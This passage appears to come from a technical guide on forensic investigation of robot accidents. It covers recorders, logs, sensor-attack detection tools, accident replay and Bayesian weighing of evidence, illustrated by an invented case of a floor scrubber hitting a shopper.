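Encryption hides the content of a robot vacuum's messages but not their size or timing. In *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024) looked for characteristic message sizes in the traffic of a Roomba i7. They triggered each of six kinds of event ten times in a home in Oslo, then tested the patterns in a second home in Drammen. The table shows the best pattern for each event.

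| Event | Recognised in the second home | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cleaning | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Someone using the app | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Someone removing the dust bin | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning triggered by another smart device | 6 of 10 | 10 |
| Cleaning started from the app | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning started with the robot's button | 0 of 10 | 0 |

Network traffic could therefore show that someone was using the app just before an accident, but it couldn't reliably show who or what started the robot. It can't show a sensor attack directly, because a lamp or a printed pattern sends nothing over the network. The traffic may also not have been recorded. According to *STITCHER* (2020), people usually don't capture it because of the storage it needs and the privacy concerns it raises.

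### Recordings from the Robot Operating System

Many research and industrial robots run the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which programs exchange sensor readings and commands as messages. ROS can save these messages in a "bag" file and play them back later. Janarthanan and Zargari (2024), in *Forensic Investigation in Robots*, used this feature to record a simulated TurtleBot3 robot's camera images, other sensor data, movements, and estimates of its position and surroundings. ROS also saved a map as a separate image, with obstacles in black, free floor in white and uncertain areas in grey.

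A ROS bag that contains the right messages is the best record for an investigator, who can use it to compare what the sensors measured with what the software did. But someone has to start the recording and choose which messages to save. Engineers often do this during development, but a scrubber in daily use may record nothing. The simulation doesn't show what a commercial robot keeps. Even good data may not show whether an attack occurred. Janarthanan and Zargari cite earlier work that found it difficult to tell a software bug from a deliberate attack in ROS.

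### Why "obstacle, 0.4 m" is not enough

Suppose a scrubber swerves into a display, and its log says only "obstacle, 0.4 m". At least three different events could have produced that line:

| What happened | Lidar scan | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| A box stood in the way | Points at 0.4 m | A box |
| Someone spoofed the lidar | Points at 0.4 m | Empty floor |
| The perception model misread a picture on the floor | No points at 0.4 m | A flat picture |

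The robot's software calculates each log entry from raw sensor data. Many different sensor readings give the same entry, so nobody can tell from the entry which one occurred. Detailed logs have the same problem if they contain only the software's conclusions.

Developers value raw data for the same reason. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording a robot's sensors, ideally without loss, for analysis after a failure. The storage required is manageable. If a camera takes 30 images a second at 50 kilobytes each, an hour fills 5.4 gigabytes, but the last minute needs only 90 megabytes. A robot could keep the latest minute by continually overwriting older images, then stop overwriting after a collision, a fall or an emergency stop.

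### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. According to Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of an open standard for robots that interact with people. It has fields for:

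- motor commands and actual motor positions
- touch, infrared, line-following and temperature sensors
- rotation and acceleration
- camera images and sound
- text commands and the robot's replies
- the robot's decisions, with reasons
- battery level and Wi-Fi status

All of these are optional. An operating record needs little beyond its size, the date and time, and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the record's contents to detect accidental errors. The draft has no lidar field, but makers can define their own fields.

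It suggests recording data from the motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or less often. In two seconds, a vacuum at its limited speed travels 61 cm and a scrubber at full speed travels two metres. They need only 8 cm and 80 cm respectively to stop, so either robot could detect an obstacle, brake and stop between two records.

| Event | Relevant fields | Would the suggested settings reveal it? |
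|---|---|---|
| Jammed camera | Camera image | Only if it is still jammed when the next image is due |
| Jammed or spoofed lidar | Decision and reason | Not without an added lidar field |
| Jammed cliff sensor | Infrared reading | Only if it overlaps a record |
| Adversarial object | Camera image, decision and reason | Perhaps, if an image happens to show the object |
| Remote takeover | Text commands, motor commands | Perhaps, if the robot logs remote commands as text |

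The infrared field holds values only up to 999, but the Create 3's cliff sensors read about 2,200 over a normal floor, so a maker would have to rescale the readings.

When the recorder is full, new records replace the oldest. At the suggested rates, a recorder with room for 400 records would cover only about 11 minutes, so a scrubber that kept working after an accident could soon overwrite the evidence. The checksum is not designed to resist tampering, so someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

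### Recorders in cars

Many cars carry an event data recorder, for which UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets approval rules. Mayer says that the recorder's data, such as speed and braking, can help to reconstruct a crash but don't necessarily explain intent or show whether a cyberattack caused the crash. For the next version of the rules, a UN working group chose ten samples a second rather than two, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. At that rate, a scrubber at full speed would move only 10 cm between samples.

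Driverless cars will have to record more. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) says these vehicles must have a system for storing safety-relevant data. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* says it logs time-stamped "data flags", such as whether the driving system followed the correct procedure when something went wrong. UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs adds continuous data around a collision, including the vehicle's movement and sensor information.

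Sensor information need not mean raw data, but an April 2026 correction to the draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. These images could show a blinded camera or a suspicious sign. They could also expose a spoofed obstacle if the log lists an object where the image shows an empty road. Seven seconds may be too short to capture a gradual position shift, which could begin minutes before the accident.

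These rules don't apply to cleaning robots, but one provision would be especially useful to copy. Under guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. Without such an interface, investigators often depend on the manufacturer. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, note that investigators may need its help to obtain crash data and special software to interpret them.

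### What the EU will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It covers commercial scrubbers but not most home vacuums, because it generally excludes household appliances. Scrubbers already on the market by then don't have to meet its new requirements.

The regulation contains three recording duties relevant here:

- The machine must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software or configuration, where that software is critical to meeting the safety requirements.
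- Its control system must keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.
- If the machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, it must record data about the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep them for one year.

The first two duties should help investigators examine a remote takeover or a faulty update, but they would hardly help with a sensor attack. Records kept under the third could show that a scrubber decided to brake or swerve, but the duty doesn't expressly require the lidar scan or camera image behind the decision. It is also unclear whether a perception model that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as self-evolving.

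The software log and the decision data serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives an injured shopper or an insurer no direct right to see them.

### Tampering and preservation

A third party who only shines a light at a robot can't edit its log, so signs of tampering with the log point to someone with access to the robot or its account, such as a remote intruder, an employee, the owner or the maker. That person may not be the attacker. For example, an owner who had taped over the cliff sensors might reset the robot to hide having done so.

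Mayer lists ways of tampering with vehicle evidence and suggests responses. Several carry over to cleaning robots:

| Tampering | Response |
|---|---|
| Resetting the device or deleting app data | Secure the cloud records early and compare robot, phone and cloud |
| Replacing or altering software | Preserve the installed version, its digital signature and the update history |
| Changing the clock | Compare it with independent clocks and state the remaining uncertainty |
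| Destroying or withholding the device | Obtain legal authority quickly and use the maker's records |

Mayer's procedure rates each source by how soon it will disappear, how relevant and trustworthy it is, and how hard, risky or intrusive it would be to collect. This is a conceptual framework that nobody has yet tested on a range of real cases, but it suggests a sensible order for a scrubber accident:

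1. Make the area safe and stop the machine from moving, without cutting its power if possible. Photograph its screen and sensor windows.
2. Record the time and lighting, and photograph nearby objects and mirrors, including from the height of the robot's sensors.
3. Ask the building for its security footage and the maker for its cloud records on the same day. Ask the maker in writing to suspend deletion and software updates.
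4. Decide whether to disconnect the robot from the network. Mayer warns that disconnection can prevent remote deletion but may also interrupt logging or stop data from reaching the cloud.
5. Copy the robot's memory and calculate a cryptographic hash of the copy, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can't show whether someone altered the data before the copy was made.

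The third step depends on voluntary cooperation unless the investigator has legal powers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that outside investigators often need the provider's help to reach the longest-lasting evidence. It also warns about testing a system that only approximates the one in the incident. This could happen if the maker updates the robot's perception model the day after an accident.

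The clocks on different devices may disagree even if nobody has tampered with them. If a scrubber's clock is 40 seconds behind the security camera's and the machine travels at one metre per second, matching the two records by their timestamps could misplace it by up to 40 metres. An investigator can correct a constant difference by finding an event that appears in both records, such as the scrubber leaving its charging station.

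## Testing the records for signs of an attack

Once the investigator has copied the records and aligned their timestamps, they can check whether the sensor readings fit the way the robot moved. They can also re-run the accident with one thing changed, in software or on a real floor.

### The residual test

A cleaning robot can't jump sideways or double its speed in a tenth of a second, so its recent movement predicts its next sensor readings fairly well. The residual is the difference between a sensor's actual reading and the predicted one. To judge whether a residual is unusually large, the investigator divides it by the typical size of the random error, or noise.

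Suppose a scrubber is driving straight ahead at one metre per second and matches its lidar scans ten times a second. Its wheel encoders predict that it will be 0.10 m further forward at the next scan. Scan matching instead puts it 0.40 m forward and 0.10 m to the left, so the residuals are 0.30 m and 0.10 m. If the noise in each direction is 0.05 m, the score is

$$\left(\frac{0.30}{0.05}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.10}{0.05}\right)^2 = 36 + 4 = 40$$

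Sums of squared random errors follow the chi-square distribution. For two measurements, noise alone pushes the score above 9.21 only 1% of the time, so a score of 40 needs another explanation.

At ten readings a second, however, a 1% error rate means a false alarm about every ten seconds. The investigator should therefore look for a run of high scores. Three in a row would occur by chance only about once in 28 hours if successive errors were independent. They often aren't, because a wet patch of floor can disturb several readings in a row.

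The result also depends on the assumed noise. If the true noise on a wet floor is 0.10 m, the score in the example falls from 40 to 10. If an investigator still assumed 0.05 m, nearly a third of ordinary readings would exceed the 9.21 threshold. The noise figure should therefore come from normal runs of the same machine on the same floor.

Detecting a gradual attack requires a longer stretch of data. The sliding false wall described earlier shifted each scan match by 2.5 cm, which scores only 0.25. Averaging over many scans cancels most of the random error but leaves a steady shift intact. Over 40 scans, the noise in the average residual falls to $0.05/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.8 cm, so the average shift of 2.5 cm scores 10, above the 99% threshold of 6.63 for a single measurement. By then the robot's estimated position is off by a metre, which may be too late to prevent an accident, but investigators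 can still use the test afterwards.

A high score doesn't show which measurement was wrong. The scrubber would also score 40 if its lidar were right and its wheels had slipped, so that the encoders gave a false prediction.

### Finding the sensor that was wrong

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extended the residual test to identify which sensor is giving false readings. The team ran their system, RIDS, on a Khepera, a small two-wheeled research robot with wheel encoders and a lidar. A motion-capture system in the room also tracked the robot's position.

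RIDS runs several calculations side by side, each based on the assumption that a different sensor is correct. Each calculation predicts the robot's next position from the commands to its wheels, corrects the prediction with that sensor's reading, and measures how far the other sensors disagree. RIDS then keeps the calculation that fits the data best. Because it doesn't take a majority vote, it can work even when two of the three sensors give false readings.

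The team ran 20 experiments, 11 with attacks and nine without. On average, false alarms occurred at 0.86% of the moments tested, and the rate of missed attacks was 0.97%. Detection took an average of 0.40 seconds, with averages of 0.35 seconds for attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds for interference with the wheels. RIDS also estimated how much an attack had changed the data. When the researchers shifted the reported position by 7 cm, it calculated a shift of 6.9 cm. It did not detect shifts of less than 2 cm.

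These results came from a robot moving at about 5 cm per second in a three-by-four-metre space. It travelled 2 cm in the average detection time, whereas a scrubber at full speed would travel 40 cm. A cleaning robot also has no motion-capture system to check its position. If its lidar and wheel encoders disagree, it may have only an inertial sensor to help decide between them.

Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, took a different approach. Their system, DeLorean, starts work when a separate detector raises an alarm. For each quantity that a sensor measures, it compares recent changes with a limit calculated from attack-free runs:

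$$\delta = \text{median} + k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

The researchers choose $k$ by experiment for each vehicle. Suppose a robot's heading normally changes by 0.5° between readings, with a standard deviation of 0.2°. With $k = 3$, the limit is $0.5° + 3 \times 0.2° = 1.1°$. DeLorean checks two changes within the last four readings and flags the sensor as the cause only if both exceed the limit, so a single jolt from a door sill shouldn't cause a false alarm.

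DeLorean had a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 5% in attacks on several sensors at once. Dash and colleagues tested it on four real and two simulated vehicles, including two ground rovers. But the sensors were GPS, gyroscopes, accelerometers, barometers and magnetometers, so the figures don't cover lidar or cameras.

Both systems detect inconsistencies but can't show whether someone caused them deliberately. Guo and colleagues say that RIDS does not distinguish an attack from a fault, or one method of attack from another that produces the same false data. In one experiment, they jammed a wheel, and RIDS correctly reported an attack. Hair wound around a vacuum's axle could produce the same data and the same report.

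### Re-running the accident with one change

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause by removing it and keeping everything else the same. If the accident happens with the suspected cause present but not without it, then it contributed to the accident.

Suppose a scrubber swerved into a display, and its lidar scans contain a cluster of points where the security footage shows empty floor. The investigator first replays the unaltered scans through a copy of the robot's software, which should produce the same swerve. If it doesn't, the replay isn't reliable enough to use. The investigator then deletes the cluster and runs the software again. If the swerve disappears, the cluster caused it. As a control, the investigator can delete the same number of points elsewhere, and the swerve should remain.

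A recording is valid only until the replayed robot does something the real one did not. If the replayed scrubber drives straight on where the real one didn't, it soon reaches places where the real one never took a scan. From then on, a simulator has to supply the readings.

The research tool *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) replays accidents involving drones and rovers, while *ROCAS* (Feng and colleagues) re-creates accidents involving driverless cars. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) also covers driverless cars, but it analyses the recording without re-running it, so its method isn't strictly counterfactual replay.

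| | RVPLAYER | ROCAS | ACAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Trustworthy logs, the true accident position, a model of the vehicle and at least one sound chain of sensor data | Positions of the vehicle and nearby objects, the driving software and a simulator | Messages between the software's modules |
| Changes | Sensors used, settings, safety checks or outside forces | Nearby objects, then software settings | Nothing |
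| Names a cause by | Finding the smallest change that prevents the accident, or the sensor that conflicts with verified data | Finding the smallest changes that prevent the accident | Comparing predictions and plans with what happened next |
| Measured success | Correct cause for every attack studied, with no false positives | Faulty setting found for 10 of 12 types of accident | Causes found in 103 of 110 recordings |

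#### RVPLAYER

RVPLAYER separates outside forces from the vehicle's own movement. It uses a model to predict the vehicle's acceleration from its motor commands, then subtracts the prediction from the measured acceleration. The difference is the combined effect of wind, friction and other disturbances, which the tool reapplies in a simulator.

If the replay ends where the real accident happened, the logs are probably accurate, and RVPLAYER searches for a setting or safety check that was at fault. If it ends somewhere else, a sensor probably reported false data. The tool then checks one sensor against the true accident position and uses each verified sensor to check the next. The true position is easy to establish for a vacuum lying at the foot of a staircase.

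RVPLAYER can also estimate when spoofing began. Suppose a spoofed position starts to drift by 5 cm per second. The error is too small at first to stand out, but its rate of growth jumps from zero to 5 cm per second when the attack starts. With ten samples a second, the second derivative of the error is 0.5 m/s² at that moment and close to zero before and after. Most estimates were within about a second of the true start, and the worst one for a drone or rover was off by 2.3 seconds. An investigator could use this estimate to find the right moment in the security footage.

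Of the 1,194 attacks tested, 1,146 were GPS attacks applied to recordings of car journeys, and only 48 involved drones or rovers. In one of those, which resembles a scrubber accident, a rover hit a dummy person and its crash check failed to detect the collision. RVPLAYER traced the failure to two conditions in the check after 152 replays in just under two hours.

Tracing an accident to a sensor does not show that someone attacked it. In test flights with real drones, Choi and colleagues degraded the GPS signal to imitate the effect of tall buildings. Five flights strayed more than a metre off course, and RVPLAYER correctly identified GPS as the cause each time. The tool would also identify GPS as the cause if someone had spoofed the signal.

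The method needs little storage. A rover's full log took 0.35 gigabytes a day, and RVPLAYER cut this by more than 90% in normal operation by recording less when the model predicted the movement well. However, those rovers carried no lidar or camera, whose data would take much more space.

#### ROCAS

ROCAS rebuilds the scene in a simulator and looks for the smallest change to nearby objects that prevents the accident. It then compares the accident with the accident-free version to find which software module diverged first, and searches only that module's settings. Apollo, one of the two driving systems tested, has 1,114 settings. When Feng and colleagues searched all the modules instead, they found no faulty setting within 12 hours.

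The smallest change that prevents an accident may not identify its underlying cause. In one type of accident, a car moving at 0.98 m/s crossed the driverless car's path, and increasing the crossing car's speed to 1.2 m/s prevented the collision. But the underlying problem was a setting that treated anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. A similar threshold in a scrubber could make it treat a slowly walking shopper as stationary.

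All 144 accidents happened in simulation. In the two accident types for which ROCAS found no faulty setting, the software lacked a feature it needed, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side.

ROCAS can fail to reproduce an accident caused by a sensor attack because its simulator generates new sensor data from the recorded positions of objects. A lamp or mirror used in the attack will have no effect unless someone adds it to the simulated scene. If an accident repeatedly fails to recur in the simulation, the original sensor data may have been false, or the simulation may be inaccurate.

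#### ACAV

At each moment in the recording, ACAV compares where the software predicted another vehicle would go with where that vehicle later went. It also checks whether the car's plan was safe and whether the car followed it.

Sun and colleagues then planted known faults in the driving software and analysed the 1,206 resulting accidents. ACAV was correct in 96.44% of cases with prediction faults and 85.73% of those with planning faults. The result from the original software, 103 out of 110, is less informative because all 103 accidents happened in simulated rain or snow, which led ACAV to list "vehicle out of control" as a cause of each.

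ACAV's five types of cause don't include sensor or perception faults. Because it treats later recorded positions as correct, it would probably treat a spoofed obstacle as real. In a suspected attack, it would mainly help show whether the prediction or planning software had made a mistake of its own.

### Control-software bugs and altered models

MAYDAY, a tool for investigating drone crashes, looks for bugs in the control software. It works backwards through the drone's controllers to find the first one whose values went wrong, then identifies the code responsible. This method could help when a scrubber's sensor data are correct but the machine still steers into a wall.

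Choi and colleagues compared MAYDAY with their own tool on 12 attacks that tampered with a vehicle's settings. MAYDAY found the relevant part of the code in six of them. MAYDAY does not cover sensor spoofing or accidents caused by outside disturbances. In another example, Choi and colleagues raised one drone setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone could fly normally for days and then crash on a sharp turn in strong wind, and MAYDAY identified the wrong controller as the cause. An investigator should therefore check old changes to a robot's settings as well as recent ones.

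*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) studies drones whose perception models keep learning in flight. An attacker can place misleading objects in view so that the model learns a backdoor. The FIRA system sends selected parts of the changing model to the ground, where investigators rebuild the model after a crash. They then test it for a backdoor and trace whether its commands led to the crash.

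FIRA correctly attributed 46 of 48 simulated crashes (95.8%) to the backdoored model. But attacks caused all 48 crashes, so the test doesn't show how often FIRA would attribute a crash to a sound model when something else caused it. An investigator most needs to know that error rate before accusing anyone.

FIRA also assumes that the drone is lost. A cleaning robot is usually still there, so the investigator may be able to copy the whole model. If the copy's cryptographic hash matches that of the maker's release, that copy is unaltered. This rules out a backdoor that the model learned on the robot, but not one planted before release, or an adversarial object, which fools a model without changing it.

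### Recovering an attack from a stored image

If the robot stored an image of the suspicious scene, the investigator can try to separate the attacker's change from the original picture. For a digital attack, the stored image is $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the change. Usually nobody has the clean image, so researchers train a second network, called a denoiser, on pairs of clean and attacked images. It produces an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean image, and subtraction gives the estimated change:

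$$\hat{\delta} = x' - \hat{x}$$

If the estimate is good, the perception model should label $\hat{x}$ correctly. In the toy recogniser described earlier, the attack lowered the score for "cable" from 6 to −4, so removing it should restore a score of about 6. Removing a random change of the same size is a useful control, because it would typically move the score by only about 0.1 and leave the wrong label in place.

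The recovered change may also show how someone made it. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast method leaves changes of equal size across the image, a patch leaves large ones in one area, and other methods leave uneven changes throughout. A classifier trained on a fixed list of known methods can pick the closest match, but it will match even an unfamiliar attack to something on the list. Knowing the method also doesn't identify the attacker, since anyone can use published software.

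Results on digital images may not hold for a printed patch that a moving robot films, for several reasons:

- Printing and filming alter the pattern, as described earlier, so the recovered version may look quite unlike the designer's file.
- The patch hides part of the scene, so the denoiser has to guess what was behind it.
- Image compression discards fine detail. The stored copy may get the correct label even though the live image got the wrong one.

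For a patch, it is often simpler to cover part of the image and run the model again. A mask of 80 × 80 pixels fits in 48 non-overlapping positions in a 640 × 480 image. If the label becomes correct only when the mask covers a poster, the model was probably relying on the poster. The mask can also confuse the model, so the investigator should test it on ordinary images from the same robot too.

Both methods require the exact model that was running at the time of the accident.

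### Putting the object back

If the suspicious object survives, the investigator can put it back at the scene and see whether the error recurs. Feng and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation by removing the red truck that had made a car brake. A physical test uses the real camera and lighting, which a simulator only approximates.

Because the object is evidence, the investigator should leave it unaltered and make copies for comparison. The robot then repeats its approach with four versions of the scene:

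| Version | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|
| Original object | The error is repeatable |
| Copy with the pattern covered in a plain, similar colour | The object's shape, position or colour is enough |
| Copy with the pattern cut up and rearranged | The colours or general clutter are enough |
| No object | Something else in the scene, or the robot itself, is responsible |

A fifth version, an exact copy, shows whether copying affects the result. If the original causes the error and the exact copy doesn't, the printer may have changed the colours or finish, and the other copies are then poor comparisons.

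The investigator should run each version several times. Suppose the robot makes the error in nine of ten runs with the original and one of ten with the covered copy. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about once in 1,800 such tests. With only three runs of each, even three errors against none would occur by chance once in 20 tests. The investigator should also mix up the order of the runs so that fading daylight or a draining battery doesn't affect one version more than the other.

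The test must not repeat the injury. A padded dummy can stand in for a person, and someone should keep a hand on the emergency stop. If the robot fell down a staircase, the investigator can recreate the robot's approach on a level floor and mark the edge with a line that the robot can't detect. This setup shows whether the robot would have driven past the edge because of a mapping or recognition error. It can't test the cliff sensors, because the floor continues beyond the line.

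### Tests that don't need raw sensor data

Many cleaning robots keep only maps, run histories or short log entries. Some tests are still possible, but each leaves an important question open.

| Available evidence | Possible test | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimates, wheel counts and motor commands | Residual test on the robot's movement | Did false lidar points or an ordinary matching error cause the jump? |
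| Lists of detected objects and messages between modules | Analysis like that of ROCAS or ACAV | Were the detected objects real? |
| Maps and run histories | Comparison with earlier and later runs | What did the sensors measure? |
| The robot and the suspicious object | Re-enactment | Was the object in the same place during the accident? |
| The robot alone | Measuring known distances with each sensor, and comparing the software with the maker's release | Did something disturb the sensors temporarily? |

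RVPLAYER's method for finding a spoofed sensor needs each sensor's separate readings, not just position estimates, because sensor fusion may already have filtered out the false readings or blended them into those estimates. The test of covering parts of an image likewise requires the image itself.

Re-enactment needs the fewest records, but it requires the software the robot was running at the time of the accident. If the robot has updated itself since then, the investigator should ask the maker to install the earlier version on an identical machine and leave the original robot untouched.

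Brief jamming is the hardest attack to test for afterwards. If someone shone a lamp at a scrubber for two seconds and the machine stored only "obstacle, 0.4 m", the investigator would have no false reading to analyse and no object to put back, and would have to rely on security footage or a witness.

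## Reaching a finding, with a worked case

Suppose a floor scrubber is cleaning the upper level of a shopping centre on a Saturday evening. Its taught route passes three metres from the top of a staircase. The machine drifts towards the stairs and hits a shopper who has just come up them. She falls down four steps and breaks her wrist, and the machine stops a metre from the edge. The centre's manager says somebody must have hacked the machine. The accident and its numbers are invented, but an investigator could work in the same order after a real one.

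### Securing the facts and building a timeline

Fernández Llorca and colleagues advise crash investigators to start at the scene and collect the facts before beginning the analysis, then to put the events in order and work out the chain of causes. In this case, the investigator secures the scene and the records as described earlier. Photographs show no barrier in front of the stairs, although the manual calls for one.

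The robot's log contains motor commands, wheel counts and the positions calculated by scan matching, but no raw lidar scans. The robot's clock is 12 seconds behind the security camera's, so the investigator corrects the log's times before combining the two records.

| Corrected time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19:42:05 | Log | The lidar position starts to drift away from the wheel odometry |
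| 19:42:25 | Log | The difference reaches 2 m |
| 19:42:27 | Camera | The shopper reaches the top of the stairs, 50 cm in front of the machine |
| 19:42:28 | Camera and log | The machine hits her and makes an emergency stop |

The scrubber needs about 80 cm to stop from full speed, so it would have hit her even if it had detected her at once. Investigators therefore need to explain why it was so close to the stairs. The footage shows its true path, which matches the wheel odometry, so the lidar position was wrong.

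### Lessons from staged robot accidents

The investigator also has to interview the shopper, the manager and the cleaning staff, and decide whether to read the log first. Researchers in Britain have staged robot accidents to study such questions. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) announced three staged accidents, with volunteers as the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) described a plan for one in which a neighbour finds an 85-year-old woman collapsed near her assisted-living robot. An actor would play the woman, and the people playing the neighbour and the paramedic would not know in advance that there had been an accident.

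Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, report an exercise from February 2024. A volunteer played a warehouse worker wearing a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. In the scenario, the worker scuffles with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. Later, while the worker is working alone, the suit stops responding and a box hits him in the face. Other volunteers played a second supervisor, a manager, a paramedic and the manufacturer's expert. Only the volunteer playing the worker knew the whole scenario.

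Two investigators who had not seen the accident inspected the scene and the suit, interviewed everyone, and then read the data from an ethical black box. It had recorded 12 values once a second. They reached two findings:

- **The scuffle, low confidence.** The suit's arms had apparently not moved, which suggested that the worker hadn't pushed his supervisor. But a fault had prevented the black box from recording the muscle sensors, so the investigators couldn't be sure.
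- **The falling box, high confidence.** All the recorded values dropped to zero, which the investigators took as proof that the suit had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had planned the power cut.

The log alone was weaker evidence of a power cut than claimed. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but also says that such a record could mean a fault in the black box itself. It therefore recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working. A scrubber's log needs a heartbeat entry too, since a row of zeros from the lidar could mean jamming, a broken sensor or a broken recorder.

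The investigators said afterwards that they should have read the data before the interviews so they could ask more specific questions. They also warned that a log can be both persuasive and misleading, because it records only part of what happened. For the scrubber, a reasonable compromise is to hear each witness's account first, then read the log and go back with specific questions. The investigators also had no exoskeleton expert and had trouble interpreting the data. Nobody in the scenario attacked the suit, so the exercise doesn't show whether investigators would recognise an attack.

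### What each hypothesis predicts

Before testing anything, the investigator writes down what each possible cause should have left behind.

| Hypothesis | Lidar position and wheels | Repeat runs | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar spoofing | Conflict | Normal without the attacker | A person, device or mirror in view of the lidar |
| Lidar jamming | Erratic or missing lidar position | Normal without the source | A light source in view of the lidar |
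| Adversarial object | Agreement | Error returns if the object is still there | A suspicious object on the footage |
| Wheel slip | Conflict, with the wheels wrong | Error may return on a wet floor | Water on the floor |
| Crowd or moved display | Conflict | Error returns when the surroundings are the same | People or furniture hiding the walls |
| Software bug | Either | Error returns in the same conditions | Similar reports from other customers |
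| Remote takeover | Agreement | Normal | A login, or commands that don't follow the planned path |

The motor commands followed the planned path, and the maker's server recorded no remote session. The scrubber's true path matched its wheel readings, which makes wheel slip unlikely. The position estimated from the lidar drifted smoothly, which fits spoofing better than jamming. The investigator then runs the scrubber along the same route on five nights after closing, and it never leaves its path.

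### Weighing the evidence

This evidence fits spoofing, but it also fits some ordinary causes. To weigh them, the investigator starts with the *prior odds*, which express how likely spoofing was before anyone looked at the evidence. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable that evidence is under spoofing ($S$) than under an ordinary cause ($O$):

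$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(O \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid O)}$$

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999. There is no reliable figure for how often attacks cause such accidents, so this is only an assumption. Suppose also that 90% of spoofing accidents would produce a conflict between lidar and wheels, compared with 9% of ordinary accidents, which gives a ratio of 10. The fault would fail to recur on site after 90% of spoofing accidents and 18% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 5. Then

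$$\frac{1}{999} \times 10 \times 5 = \frac{50}{999}$$

which is a probability of 50/1,049, or about 5%. The result is easier to picture with whole accidents. Of 100,000 accidents, 100 would involve spoofing and 99,900 would have ordinary causes. Both pieces of evidence would turn up in 81 of the spoofing accidents and about 1,618 of the ordinary ones. Spoofing explains the evidence much better, but ordinary accidents are so much more common that they still account for most of the matching cases.

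Footage from a second camera then shows a man on the opposite gallery aiming a device at the scrubber from just before the drift began until the collision. If such footage is 200 times more likely with spoofing than without it, the odds of spoofing rise to 10,000 to 999, a probability of about 91%.

The ratio of 200 depends on what the footage shows. It would be right if, for example, cameras recorded someone aiming a device in 60% of spoofing accidents and 0.3% of ordinary ones. But people like to film robots, so the device might be a phone. If someone is pointing a phone at the scrubber in 6% of ordinary accidents, the ratio is only 10 and the probability of spoofing is 33%.

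#### When the factors overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, under each hypothesis, one piece of evidence doesn't make another more likely. That may not be true here, because a Saturday evening crowd can hide the walls from the lidar and make scan matching fail. The crowd would explain both the conflict between lidar and wheels and why the fault didn't recur at night in an empty building.

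Suppose the fault fails to recur 60% of the time, instead of 18%, when an ordinary cause produced the conflict. The second ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 instead of 5. The probability of an attack drops from 5% to 1.5% without the video and from 91% to 75% with it. The investigator can test this by repeating the run with volunteers standing where the shoppers stood. If the machine drifts again, the crowd is a likely cause.

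The prior matters just as much. If a dismissed employee had threatened to sabotage the scrubber, prior odds of 1 to 99 might be reasonable, though the investigator must not count the threat again as separate evidence. If the lidar randomizes its pulse timing, which makes spoofing harder, 1 to 9,999 might be fairer.

| Prior odds of spoofing | Without the video | With the video | With the video, allowing for the crowd |
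|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 34% | 99% | 97% |
| 1 to 999 | 5% | 91% | 75% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 0.5% | 50% | 23% |

When investigators use numerical weights to decide which evidence to collect first, Mayer similarly recommends trying other plausible weights to see whether the ranking changes. Here, the report should give the range of results and the assumptions behind it, because "91%" alone would seem more precise than the evidence justifies.

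### Excluded, not found or not determined

Now suppose that the second camera had shown nobody aiming anything. How far that counts against spoofing depends on whether the camera would have shown an attacker. If the chance of that is $d$, and the footage hardly ever shows such a person in an ordinary accident, finding nobody multiplies the odds by about $1 - d$. Starting from 5%, three levels of camera coverage lead to three different findings:

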